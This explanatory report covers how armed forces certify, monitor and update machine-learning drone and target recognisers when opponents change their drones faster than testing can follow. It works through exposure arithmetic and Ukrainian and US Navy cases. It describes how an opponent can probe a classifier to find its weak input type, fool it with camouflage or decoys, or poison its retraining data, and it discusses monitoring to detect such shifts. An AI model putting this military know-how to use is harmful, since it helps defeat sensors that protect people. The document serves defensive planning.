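# Updating military AI when opponents adapt faster than it can be certified

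## What certification shows and how an opponent can undo it

Armed forces use machine-learning models to pick out drones, vehicles and radio signals in sensor data. Before a model goes into service, test teams and reviewers check how well it handles the inputs they expect. An opponent can then change those inputs, and may do so faster than anyone can repeat the checks.

Suppose an air-defence post at a military base uses a model to recognise drones. Its developers trained it on camera and radar recordings of the drones the opponent was flying at the time. A test team measured how often it missed a drone, and officials read the result before approving the model for service. Some weeks later, the opponent begins to fly a new airframe whose wing shape and radar return are unlike anything in the training recordings. The model labels some of the new drones as birds and misses others altogether.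 The software has not changed since approval, but the miss rate measured in testing no longer describes how the model performs at the post.

The case is invented, but Ukraine does field around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Any model that has to recognise so many types depends on a library of recordings that can go out of date whenever a manufacturer changes a design.

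*Certification* is the formal finding, based on tests and reviews, that a force may use a system for a stated purpose under stated conditions. *Qualification* is the testing that supports the finding. Officials want both to provide *assurance*, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system's failure rate or the harm it does stays below a stated level. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely from inside the Pentagon's AI office, defines assurance more broadly, as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. This definition applies only when the system is "operating within its defined scope". An opponent can push a system outside that scope by changing its inputs, without touching the system itself.

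Certification also leaves *residual risk*, the risk that remains after a force has finished applying mitigations. Kapusta and colleagues accept that no AI system is free of it. They ask reviewers to judge both the residual risks they know about and the risk that they have badly misunderstood them. A new airframe mostly increases the risk of misunderstanding.

### The gates before fielding

In the US military, certification consists of several separate approvals. For weapons with autonomous functions, the main policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. A system can need up to six approvals.

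- Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system. Government test teams measure the model on held-out data, meaning examples that the developers kept back from training, and compare the result with the requirement.
- Operational testing puts the whole system into realistic conditions. For the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that it oversees, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether the testing was rigorous and took potential adversary action into account.
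- A weapons safety review looks for hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm, and rates the risk by how severe a mishap would be and how probable it is. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sets out the method.
- An authority to operate is the cybersecurity approval to run the software on military networks. For counter-drone systems it has taken months.
- In a legal review, lawyers check whether the weapon and its intended use are lawful. For counter-drone weapons the Pentagon now expects an answer generally within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the information they need.
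- Senior review applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once someone has activated them. Three of the Pentagon's top officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different three before fielding.

The durations come from a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in autumn 2026 to speed up counter-drone approvals. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that it orders a single department-wide process to cut the time needed to get an authority to operate from months to days or weeks, for systems that testers have already validated. The memorandum also targets safety reviews as a bottleneck but sets no separate deadline for them. If an approving official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's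 office, according to the department's release, *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). These targets show what the Pentagon wants for one class of system, and it would be unwise to plan the update of a different kind of system around them.

Senior review has no typical duration. In 2023 the trade outlet Breaking Defense cited an earlier Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The outlet suggested that either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to trigger the review, or any that did had received a waiver. The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms that the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

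The air-defence post would probably not need senior review either. Directive 3000.09 exempts weapons that defend a staffed installation against sudden or massed attack, provided that an operator supervises them and the targets are objects, not people. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons and does not cover systems that are not weapons, such as a recogniser that only raises an alarm, though the other gates still apply. CSIS notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, so anyone with a live case should check which text is in force.

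Six gates can still miss a weakness that falls between them, even when each reviewing body approves its own part correctly. Kapusta and colleagues point out that performance testing, safety, cybersecurity and ethics reviews have traditionally run in isolation, each with its own criteria. In their example, a penetration-testing team looks for familiar software holes but never checks whether a subtly altered input could make the model misclassify what it sees. A safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable but doesn't consider that the same altered input could set off an unsafe manoeuvre.

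The work continues after the system is fielded. Directive 3000.09 tells the services to monitor for changes in the design or operational environment that call for more testing. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports a similar rule for AI generally, in a Pentagon software instruction in force since 8 September 2026. Components must verify that performance benchmarks are sufficient before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. An update must then go through some of the gates again, depending on how far it departs from what officials approved.

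### What a test result covers

A system's *input distribution* is the mix of situations, signals and images it meets, and how often it meets each. A test measures the average failure rate over a sample from one such distribution, and that rate applies in the field only to the extent that the inputs there resemble the sample.

This matters less for conventional software, because engineers can read the rules in the code and reason about cases they never tested. A learned model has no such rules to read. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, can change with small changes in the input, and depend in complicated ways on the training data. The guidebook concludes that these features, together with the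 usual rapid pace of configuration changes, weaken testers' and executives' ability to generalise from particular tests.

More test data would help, but a team can collect only so much. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a National Academies study of AI testing in the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that will be inaccurate in the cold because it has no training data from below-freezing weather. Operators can't rely on the model to flag the problem, because current models, according to the chapter, cannot robustly detect that an input lies outside what they were trained on. In the opening case, the operator may see "bird" on the screen with no sign that anything is wrong.

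An average can also hide a weakness that the test did sample. Suppose a model meets 20 types of input, all equally common. It fails on 0.5% of cases in 19 of the types and on 30% of cases in the last. Each type contributes its share of the inputs multiplied by its failure rate:

| | Share at test | Failure rate | Contribution at test | Share after the opponent's change | Contribution after the change |
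|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ordinary types together | 95% | 0.5% | 0.475% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The weak type | 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 60% | 18% |
| All inputs | 100% | | 1.975% | 100% | 18.2% |

In the test, the model fails about 2% of the time. If the opponent raises the weak type to 60% of inputs, the failure rate rises to 18.2%, even though the model is unchanged. If the weak type makes up a share *p* of the inputs, the overall failure rate is 0.5% + 29.5% × *p*. If a force had set a ceiling of 5%, the model would exceed it once the weak type passed about 15% of inputs, well before the opponent had reorganised its whole fleet.

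The original test was correct. In 1,000 test cases with this mix, the team would expect about 20 failures, about 15 of them among the 50 cases of the weak type. An update team should first ask for a breakdown of failures by type, because the total alone doesn't show which weakness an opponent could exploit. The breakdown can show this only for types that somebody thought to separate.

The new airframe is a harder case because it amounts to a twenty-first type that the test never sampled. Suppose it makes up 60% of inputs and the other 20 types share the remaining 40% equally. Failures on the old types then add about 0.8 percentage points to the overall failure rate, while failures on the new type could add anywhere from 0 to 60. The certified evidence is therefore consistent with an overall failure rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 60.8%.

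### Ordinary drift and deliberate shift

*Distribution shift* is a change in the mix of inputs a system receives after it has been trained or tested. Much of it is unintentional. The National Academies list slow changes in the landscapes that satellites photograph, dirt on sensors, and updates to sensor software, and they call detecting such shifts a major challenge.

Drift of this kind can do serious damage, but it isn't aimed at a model's weak points. In the 20-type example, suppose chance raises one type to 60% of inputs and the other 19 share the rest equally. In 19 cases out of 20, the type that grows is an ordinary one, so the weak type shrinks to about 2% of inputs and the failure rate falls to about 1.1%. In the remaining case, the weak type grows and the failure rate is 18.2%. The average over all 20 possibilities is 1.975%, the same as in the test. Real drift is less tidy than this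 (snow can degrade every type at once), but the example shows that an opponent who can choose the weak type can produce the 18.2% rate every time.

An *adaptive adversary* is an opponent who observes how a system behaves and changes the inputs to make it fail, which does not require stealing the model. If the 20 types are drones and a failure means a drone gets through, the opponent can send ten of each type and count how many do. On average, three of the ten weak-type drones get through. For any one ordinary type, the chance that any of the ten gets through is about 5%. After these 200 flights, the opponent has a fair idea of which type to build more of. Real results would be noisier, since drones also survive because of fog, poor shooting or luck. The opponent would need more flights to be sure, but the method is still affordable where drones are inexpensive.

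Changing the fleet is only one way an opponent can undo certification. The National Academies describe camouflage, concealment and deception, and note that an adversary may alter an object's surroundings so that the model misclassifies it. None of these methods requires breaching the network, so strong cyber defences do not stop them.

A deliberate shift also continues after the force has responded to it, because once an update fixes the model's weakness on one type of drone, the opponent has good reason to look for another. The National Academies warn that an adversary can also manipulate the data used for retraining, including retraining after deployment, so that the model learns a response that suits the adversary. The opponent has some control over recordings of the new airframe, for example, because it chooses which drones to fly, where and when.

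Directive 3000.09 requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers can use red teams, which play the opponent and try to make the system fail. This is worth doing, and it may well expose something like the weak type before the opponent does. But testers can only test against the threats that red teams have uncovered, as the National Academies acknowledge, and only as far as those threats are detectable. Even with a good red team, the test does not cover countermeasures that the opponent invents afterwards.

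### The choice facing the update team

Back at the air-defence post, engineers have collected some recordings of the new airframe and retrained the model on them. Early results look better. Repeating the full set of tests and reviews would take longer than the post can comfortably wait, and the opponent may have changed the airframe again by the end. The team can propose an *expedited update*, a change to a fielded model that the force releases before repeating full qualification.

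Fielding an update too early or too late can get people killed. The retrained model may recognise the new drone but do worse on an old one, or mistake a friendly aircraft for a target, and the shortened tests may miss these errors. Until the update is fielded, the certified model will keep missing the new drones. US counter-drone policy has begun to treat delay as a risk too. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a memo of 5 November directs officials to record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction". The department's October release also directs them to use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals where testing supports a low or manageable risk. Neither instruction specifies how much testing is enough for a particular model in a given week. The update team has to choose between keeping a fully tested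 model that no longer works well against the new drones and fielding one that probably works better but hasn't completed its tests.

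## Comparing the opponent's speed of change with your own

How much testing the team at the air-defence post can do depends partly on how soon the opponent will change its drones again. The *adaptation interval*, T, is the average time between opponent changes that noticeably reduce a system's performance. The *response time*, R, is the time from such a change until a working update is in the field, including testing. If R is well below T, each update is useful for some time before the opponent's next change. Otherwise, the team may be retraining its model on a drone that the opponent has already replaced.

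### Estimating the response time

R starts on the day the opponent first flies the new airframe. A team that counts from the first trouble report leaves out the days when the model was failing and nobody had noticed. For the post, the steps might look like this (the durations are invented):

| Step | Ends when | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone confirms that the model is missing a new drone | 2 |
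| Data collection and labelling | The team has enough recordings, each marked with the right answer | 3 |
| Retraining | Engineers have a candidate model | 1 |
| Testing | The test team reports its results | 21 |
| Approval | The responsible official signs | 2 |
| Distribution | The post is running the new model | 1 |
| Total | | 30 |

Testing takes 70% of the time here, so it is the obvious place to look for time savings. In another programme, the slowest step could be labelling data or sending a large file to a ship over a poor satellite link. If crews only need to reload an electronic warfare data file, there is no retraining step.

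Adding up the time for each step gives the right total only if the steps happen one after another. Testers can shorten the total by days, without dropping any tests, if they assemble their test recordings while engineers are still retraining. But a candidate that fails its tests goes back to retraining, which makes the update take longer. The average time for past updates, including those that failed the first time, is a better guide to R than the planned schedule.

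### Estimating the adaptation interval

To estimate T, the team needs a dated log of opponent changes that made the model perform worse. A list of new drone types from an intelligence report is no substitute, because it may include drones that the model recognises as well as the old ones. If the log shows three harmful changes in the past 270 days, the estimate of T is 90 days. The next section covers how to tell a real drop in performance from bad luck.

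That estimate is very rough. If the opponent's changes come at random times, three changes in 270 days give a 95% confidence range of about 31 to 436 days for the true average time between changes. The log also leaves out changes that nobody noticed, which makes the recorded interval too long. The post should therefore check whether its plan still works if T is much shorter than 90 days.

### How long the force is exposed

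A force is exposed while the opponent is using something the fielded model can't yet handle. If the opponent changes every T days and each update takes R days, with R shorter than T, the force is exposed for R days out of every T, or R/T of the time.

With T at 90 days and R at 30, the post is exposed 33% of the time. Cutting testing from 21 days to 7 reduces R to 16 days and exposure to 18%. Suppose instead that the opponent changes its drones every 21 days, starting on day 0. Under the 30-day process, the update for the first change arrives on day 30, nine days after the opponent's second change. Every later update is late by the same amount, so the fielded model always suits an earlier threat. Under the 16-day process, the model matches the current threat for only five days in every 21, which leaves the post exposed 76% of the time.

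Real opponents don't keep to a timetable. If changes come at random with the same average interval, and the team starts work on each one at once, the exposed share is 1 − e^(−R/T), where e is about 2.718. The results differ most when the opponent is fast:

| T (days) | R (days) | Exposure, evenly spaced changes | Exposure, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 33% | 28% |
| 90 | 16 | 18% | 16% |
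| 21 | 30 | 100% | 76% |
| 21 | 16 | 76% | 53% |

Random timing helps the defender because some intervals are long, and an update that takes 30 days is useful for the rest of a long interval. Even spacing is the worst case for the defender at any given average interval, so R/T is a cautious estimate in this respect.

The formula also shows when shortening a test barely reduces exposure. Suppose R is 60 days and T is 21. Cutting two weeks of testing brings R down to 46 days. Exposure stays the same if the opponent's changes are evenly spaced, and falls only from 94% to 89% if they are random. Unless a cut brings R close to T or below it, the team should look for a different remedy, such as another sensor or more guns.

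### Where the formula is too simple

An exposed model rarely fails completely. In the 20-type example from the previous section, the failure rate rose from about 2% to 18.2% when the opponent favoured the weak type. If the model is exposed 33% of the time, its average failure rate is 7.4%. At 18% exposure, the average is 4.9%, just under the 5% ceiling in that example, though the rate on exposed days is still 18.2%. These averages also assume that the updated model is as good as the old one, which a seven-day test may not confirm.

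An opponent can work on airframes, radio links and flight tactics in parallel. If each changes independently every 90 days and the force takes 16 days to answer each change, the force is exposed to at least one of them 44% of the time, compared with 18% for a single change. Even this figure assumes that the force has enough engineers and testers to work on all three at once. If updates have to queue, R grows.

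Suppose the opponent starts a new design when it sees that its drones have stopped getting through, and needs D days to field it. The time between the opponent's changes, T, then depends on the force's response time, R. T equals R + D, and the exposed share is R/(R + D). With R at 30 days and D at 60, T is 90 days and exposure is 33%, as before. If the force cuts R to 16 days, T falls to 76 days. Exposure falls to 21%, instead of the 18% it would reach if T stayed at 90 days, and the force has to field nearly five updates a year instead of four.

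### Jet-powered drones over Ukraine

Russia's large-scale introduction of jet-powered attack drones in 2026 gives an idea of how long a real response can take. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), an analysis for the Ukrainian data-journalism outlet Texty.org.ua, compared the number of drones Russia launched with the number Ukraine intercepted. Ukraine's interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May, and Russian launches then declined. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June, when the gap between launches and interceptions began to widen, and about 1,500 in July.

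*Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reported that Ukraine was bringing down a little over half of the jet drones by late September. On 6 October, *Ukraine’s war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that nearly half were still getting past the defences. Three weeks later, the Ukrainian General Staff gave an interception rate of nearly 60% for the Geran-4, one of the jet-powered models (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones*).

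Much higher figures appeared in the same weeks. On 30 September the Air Force reported shooting down or jamming 84% of jet drones, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's air defense intercepts over 83% of Russian jet drones* (2026) gave a similar rate for the following day. These figures need not contradict the lower ones, because they describe particular raids or days, and Murdoch also reports a rate of 80% during some attacks. But comparing 55% on 27 September with 84% on 30 September would suggest a three-day leap that probably did not happen. The rates around 55% to 60% are a better guide to sustained performance, and they suggest only a modest gain over October.

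All of the interception figures come from Ukraine, a party to the war with its own reasons for publishing them. They also reflect far more than software. Murdoch credits F-16 and Mirage jets, mobile fire groups and interceptor drones. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) adds that Ukraine's defences rely on US satellite services, and that access to these had recently been restricted. In late October, Harasym and colleagues wrote that Ukraine still had to refine its new interceptors, mass-produce them and build the infrastructure to use them. A better recognition model can't make a slow interceptor fast enough to catch a jet-powered drone. The episode therefore gives a rough response time, in months, for a whole air-defence system, but little evidence of how fast a software team could have worked.

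Russia kept changing its drones while Ukraine was responding. In *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, Mukhina (2026) reported in September that Russian drones were expected to carry 20-element anti-jam antennas that month, about three months after the jet drones began to arrive in numbers. These antennas help a drone keep its satellite navigation despite jamming. Each system has its own T, so this gap doesn't mean that T is three months for all of them. An antenna that leaves the drone's appearance unchanged isn't an opponent change for a model that recognises drones by camera, but it may matter a great deal to a jamming unit.

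Ukrainian statements about the general pace are similar. Maria Berlinska, head of the Victory Drones project, told a defence forum in Kyiv on 25 September that technology at the front can now change within several months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. This is an informed practitioner's impression of technology as a whole. Smaller changes, such as a new flight path or coat of paint, may come faster and could still cause a model to make errors.

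Berlinska also argued for engineering forecasts that would identify Russian developments six months to a year ahead. Harasym and colleagues similarly complain that Ukraine's leaders failed to anticipate the jet drones. A warning lets the force start its update before the opponent's change appears, which reduces the exposure in the formula. If the post learns of a new airframe 10 days before it appears, and can do useful work in that time, a 30-day process leaves it exposed for 20 days out of 90, or 22% of the time. But engineers have few recordings of a drone that hasn't been fielded yet, so they may have to rely on simulation or on wreckage from early trials.

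### Project AMMO and the time to update a model

The US Navy's Project AMMO is a more direct example of the software part of the response. It concerns models that recognise underwater targets, such as mines, in data from unmanned underwater vehicles. According to Verdict (2024), the Navy started the project in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, because it worried that its models were inaccurate and slow to adapt to enemy attacks or changing environments. Five companies built tools to track, modify and redeploy the models. ExecutiveBiz reported that DIU announced in June 2024 that the tools would move into production.

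The Navy tried the tools at an exercise in the autumn of 2023. The time to update a model fell by 97%, from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Against an opponent who changes every 90 days, the Navy would never catch up with six-month updates, but with the faster ones it would be exposed about 6% of the time, provided that the few days cover the whole of R.

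The 97% figure refers to updating models, and anyone planning around it should ask whether it also includes detecting the change, formal testing and approval. If the post in the earlier example had AMMO's tools but kept its 21-day test, it would still need more than three weeks per update. It is also unclear what the six-month starting point measures. Latent AI, one of the five vendors, repeats the 97% figure but describes the six months as the time the Navy took to clear shipping zones and contested waters through human analysis with some help from AI, rather than the time it took to update a model.

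The mission also sped up by a much smaller factor than the updates did. Alex Campbell, DIU's Navy service lead, told gCaptain that the effort had helped halve the time needed to search the ocean floor for mines. The Navy has kept paying for the work, and Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported a new award that extends it beyond mine countermeasures. AMMO is good evidence that engineering time can shrink from months to days. Once it has, testing and approval are likely to make up most of R.

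### Do attackers follow a learning curve?

If opponents sped up in a predictable way, a force could forecast T instead of waiting for its log to fill. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, the preprint of a study that appeared in *Science*, came close to promising this. They counted the days on which insurgents killed coalition soldiers in each province of Afghanistan and Iraq, and measured the gaps between those days. The gaps tended to shrink according to a formula that economists use for factories whose workers get faster with practice:

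gap number *n* = first gap × *n*^(−b)

The exponent *b* sets the speed of improvement. If the first gap is 100 days and *b* is 0.5, the fourth gap is 50 days and the 25th is 20 days. *b* varied around 0.5 across provinces and was higher where the first gap was long. Johnson and colleagues used this relationship to predict later fatal days from the first gap alone, and reported that even their worst predictions had the right order of magnitude. Some of the relationship may be a by-product of the method, since shorter gaps tend to follow an unusually long first one even if nobody has learned anything.

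They explained the pattern as an arms race between the insurgents, whom they called the Red Queen, and the military, the Blue King. The insurgents' lead goes up or down at each step, like a running score of coin tosses. With a fair coin, the typical size of the lead grows with the square root of the number of steps, which gives a *b* of 0.5. *b* rises to 1 or more if the military doesn't adapt at all, and stays near zero if it matches every insurgent advance. In Iraq the gaps began to lengthen around the time of the US troop surge, so the acceleration was not inevitable.

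Critics objected first to the data. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, pointed out that the study covered about 440 fatal bomb attacks in Afghanistan, about 2% of the at least 21,000 bombs that internal military data recorded as exploded or found. The post also complained that the study dismissed rival explanations after little more than a look at two charts.

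Later work found the same shrinking gaps elsewhere but explained them differently. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, studied 910 groups worldwide between 1968 and 2008. The typical gap between attacks shrank roughly in proportion to the number a group had carried out, so the tenth gap was about a tenth as long as the first. They attribute most of this to growth. Attacks bring in recruits, who form new cells, and the cells plan attacks at the same time, each as slowly as before. Attacks did not become deadlier as groups gained experience. For an update team, this means that if drones arrive twice as often because the opponent has hired more crews, a new model won't help and the post needs more interceptors.

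Not all armed groups speed up. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used records of 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organisations and counted an attack that killed nobody as a failure. The gaps between failures shrank among groups that eventually carried out a fatal attack, but showed no significant trend among groups that never did. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) applied Johnson's curve to drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen and concluded that such escalation can be sustained only for short periods.

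The most useful study here, *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017), measured the success of attacks instead of their frequency. It covered 94,679 events involving improvised bombs in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014. The United States was spending about $4 billion a year on research and development to counter these bombs, yet a bomb was just as likely to explode in 2014 as in 2006. When the coalition jammed radio triggers, insurgents switched to other triggers. When vehicles began pushing rollers ahead of them to set off pressure plates, insurgents moved the explosive back from the plate so that it went off under the vehicle. When the coalition used metal detectors, insurgents made bombs with little metal. Trebbi and colleagues think the success rate would probably have risen without the spending, but they had no comparison group to confirm this.

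Attacks tend to come faster as a campaign goes on, but not for every group or for the whole campaign, and growth may explain the trend better than learning. None of these curves gives T directly, because an opponent can attack ten times without changing its methods, so a force that wants to know its own T still has to keep the log. The Afghan record gives reason to expect the log to keep growing, since the insurgents were still finding ways around countermeasures after eight years.

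### Slowing the opponent's learning

A force can also reduce its exposure by delaying the opponent's next change. This matters most when the opponent reacts to what it sees. The exposed share is then R/(R + D), where D is the time the opponent needs to notice and counter the update.

If R is 16 days and D is 5, exposure is 76%. Halving R to 8 days or doubling D to 10 days would reduce it to 62%. But halving R results in a 13-day cycle and about 28 updates a year, while doubling D results in a 26-day cycle and only 14 updates. Each update takes people and test time, and could introduce a new fault. Slowing the opponent is therefore the better way to get the same protection, if the force can do it without using too many resources. The advantage is greater when the force can shorten R only by dropping tests that somebody has good reason to want.

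One method is to hide what the system detects. If the opponent doesn't know whether the post recognises its drones by their shape, sound or radio link, it doesn't know which to change. The Afghan countermeasures were hard to hide because anyone by the roadside could see a roller. In Trebbi and colleagues' model of the conflict, some fraction of the defender's capability in one period adds to the attacker's capability in the next. Concealment lowers this fraction. If it is 30%, 100 units of visible defence add 30 units to the attacker's capability.

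A second layer of defence can also hide the weakness of the first. When the opponent in the previous section tried ten drones of each type, the type that the model missed 30% of the time had a 97% chance of getting at least one drone through and revealing the weakness. If a gun crew working without the model shoots down nine out of ten drones that the model misses, that type gets through only 3% of the time, and the chance that ten flights reveal the weakness falls to 26%. To get back to 97%, the opponent would need about 117 flights of each type. If it can spare only a fixed number of drones a week for probing, learning takes almost 12 times as long, and fewer drones reach the base in the meantime.

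Yin and colleagues offer a more speculative reason to deny feedback. In their mathematical model, each new attempt draws on a certain number of earlier ones. If that number is below a threshold, people who keep trying stop improving altogether, rather than improving more slowly. If the same is true of drone designers, withholding enough information could stop them from improving. But nobody in the study withheld information, so this remains a suggestion.

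Concealment does little when the opponent can see the result. When a drone hits a fuel depot, its operators can see through its camera or by satellite that the approach worked. Concealment also would not have stopped the jet drones, because their advantage over slower interceptors did not depend on knowing how Ukraine recognises them. In cases like these, faster updates or new hardware are the only real options.

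A force can also hide an improvement by not using it yet. If the post fields its retrained model today, the opponent starts learning from the results immediately. If the post saves the model for a large raid, D doesn't start to run, but the old model keeps missing drones in the smaller raids that come first. Holding back gives the test team extra days to finish its work, but it makes sense only if the force expects the large raid soon and can absorb the losses until then.

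## Detecting that inputs have shifted and choosing a response

When four drones get past the air-defence post in one night, the crew can't tell at first whether the opponent has changed something or the drones got through by chance. The team has to find out before it commits engineers and testers to an update, and the days this takes count towards the response time. It also has to identify the kind of change, because some shifts don't show up in the data that reaches the model, and retraining can't fix every shift.

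### What the opponent can change

An opponent can change the mix of types that a model already knows. *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026) attributes that figure to a Ukrainian Air Force spokesperson, who was describing some strikes in August. Propeller-driven Shaheds were still more common overall. Such a raid would contain nothing new to a model trained on both types, but if the model is worse at recognising jets, its average failure rate goes up, as it did in the 20-type example. The team can usually see this shift without knowing the true type of each drone, because the model's counts of each type change.

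A known type can also take on a new appearance. Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, June 2026) that Russia was painting military vehicles in vivid patterns that could hide them from Ukrainian drones. A truck painted this way doesn't look like the trucks in the training images. The new airframe at the post is a similar case, since it is still a drone. Shifts like these often show up in the inputs, but the team needs confirmed outcomes to know whether the model is making more mistakes.

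The hardest shift to detect is one in which an object looks the same but means something different, which statisticians call a conditional shift. Russia's Gerbera drone, first seen in July 2024, is a decoy that imitates the Shahed. Russia later began fitting some Gerberas with up to 5 kg of explosives, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia equips decoy Gerbera drones with explosive payloads*. If a model marks Gerberas as low priority, that label is sometimes wrong once some of them carry warheads, even though the camera image and the model's confidence haven't changed. Because the inputs don't reveal the change, someone has to examine wreckage or see a drone explode to discover it.

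Decoys are common enough for this to matter. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, put their share of Russian drone attacks at 38% in December 2025. The launch counts in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) imply 40%. In the 2026 opinion article *Shahed is evolving threat that will keep haunting Ukraine*, Sutea writes that a growing share of decoys carry small warheads and that defenders can't tell in real time which ones do.

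### What each signal can miss

A team in the field has four kinds of signal to work with:

| Signal | New mix of known types | Known type looks different | Same look, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the inputs | Usually visible | Often visible | Invisible |
| Changes in model confidence | Visible if the model is less sure of the type that grows | Sometimes visible | Invisible |
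| Disagreement between models or sensors | Visible if they disagree more about the type that grows | Often visible, if they rely on different features | Invisible, unless one sensor can detect the difference |
| Confirmed outcomes | Visible after a delay | Visible after a delay | Visible after a delay |

Software can look for changes in the inputs by comparing recent recordings with those from the original test, for example by brightness, speed or radar return. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers for the new recordings, and it can react within hours. But as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out, such comparisons don't measure how well the model performs, so they can raise an alarm over a harmless change. Fresh snow or a new camera lens could trigger one. Before blaming the opponent, the team should check whether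 the change appeared at every post or only one, and whether the force had just changed its own equipment.

Model confidence is the score a model gives its own answer. A fall in average confidence may mean that the inputs have become unfamiliar, but a model can also be confidently wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that monitoring without knowing the right answers relies on assumptions about the model's calibration, that these assumptions are hard to validate, and that such methods typically need many samples. A calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. A new airframe may well upset this calibration just when the team is relying on it.

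Disagreement between models can separate harmful shifts from harmless ones better than comparing inputs can. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor that produces many slightly different versions of a model's final layer. On familiar data, it repeatedly measures how far the most divergent version departs from the model's main answers to establish a normal range. After deployment, it raises an alarm when disagreement reaches the top few per cent of that range. In tests on medical records, tissue slides and everyday images, it detected harmful shifts about as well as existing methods and gave few false alarms over harmless ones.

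This guarantee holds only under certain assumptions about the shift. All the versions also learned from the same recordings, so they can make the same mistake. If they all label the new airframe a bird, there is no disagreement to detect.

Sensors that measure different things are harder to fool at the same time. Russia's jet-powered drones reach 500 to 600 km/h, according to Sutea, so if a camera model classifies an object as a bird while radar tracks it at that speed, the model must be wrong. The National Academies describe watchdog software that compares a system's output with preset limits and takes control when the output falls outside them. A very simple version would be a rule that no bird flies at 500 km/h, though it wouldn't catch a slow drone.

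Confirmed outcomes are cases in which someone has established the right answer from wreckage, damage or a careful review of the recording. They are the only direct measure of the failure rate, but they are easy to collect badly. Reviewers who look only at the model's alarms will never find the drones it labelled as birds, so they should review a random sample of everything the sensors recorded.

### How long it takes to confirm a drop

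Suppose the model normally fails on 5% of cases and the team wants to know whether the rate has risen to 10%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The usual formula for the number of outcomes is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the old failure rate and p₁ the new one. With 5% and 10%, n is about 150. If reviewers can confirm ten outcomes a day, the answer takes 15 days. The earlier timetable for the post allowed two.

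| Old rate | New rate | Outcomes needed | Days at ten a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | About 540 | 54 |
| 5% | 10% | About 150 | 15 |
| 2% | 18.2% | About 16 | 2 |

The last row shows the 20-type example after the opponent starts favouring the weak type. It uses exact probabilities because the formula is unreliable for such small numbers. This shift is large enough to become obvious within days, but smaller shifts can persist for weeks while each night's losses still look like bad luck.

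The formula assumes that the team tests once. A team that tests a fresh batch every 15 days, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule, raising an alarm only when a lower bound on the average failure rate since release exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than an agreed tolerance. The bounds allow for repeated checking, so the total chance of a false alarm stays below the chosen level however often the team checks.

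The stricter rule that gives this protection generally takes longer to raise an alarm. An average that starts at release also reacts slowly to a late change. If a model fails 5% of the time for 60 days and 10% of the time for the next 15, its average over all 75 days is only 6%. Against an opponent who keeps changing, the team should restart the average at planned intervals and divide its allowance for false alarms among those intervals.

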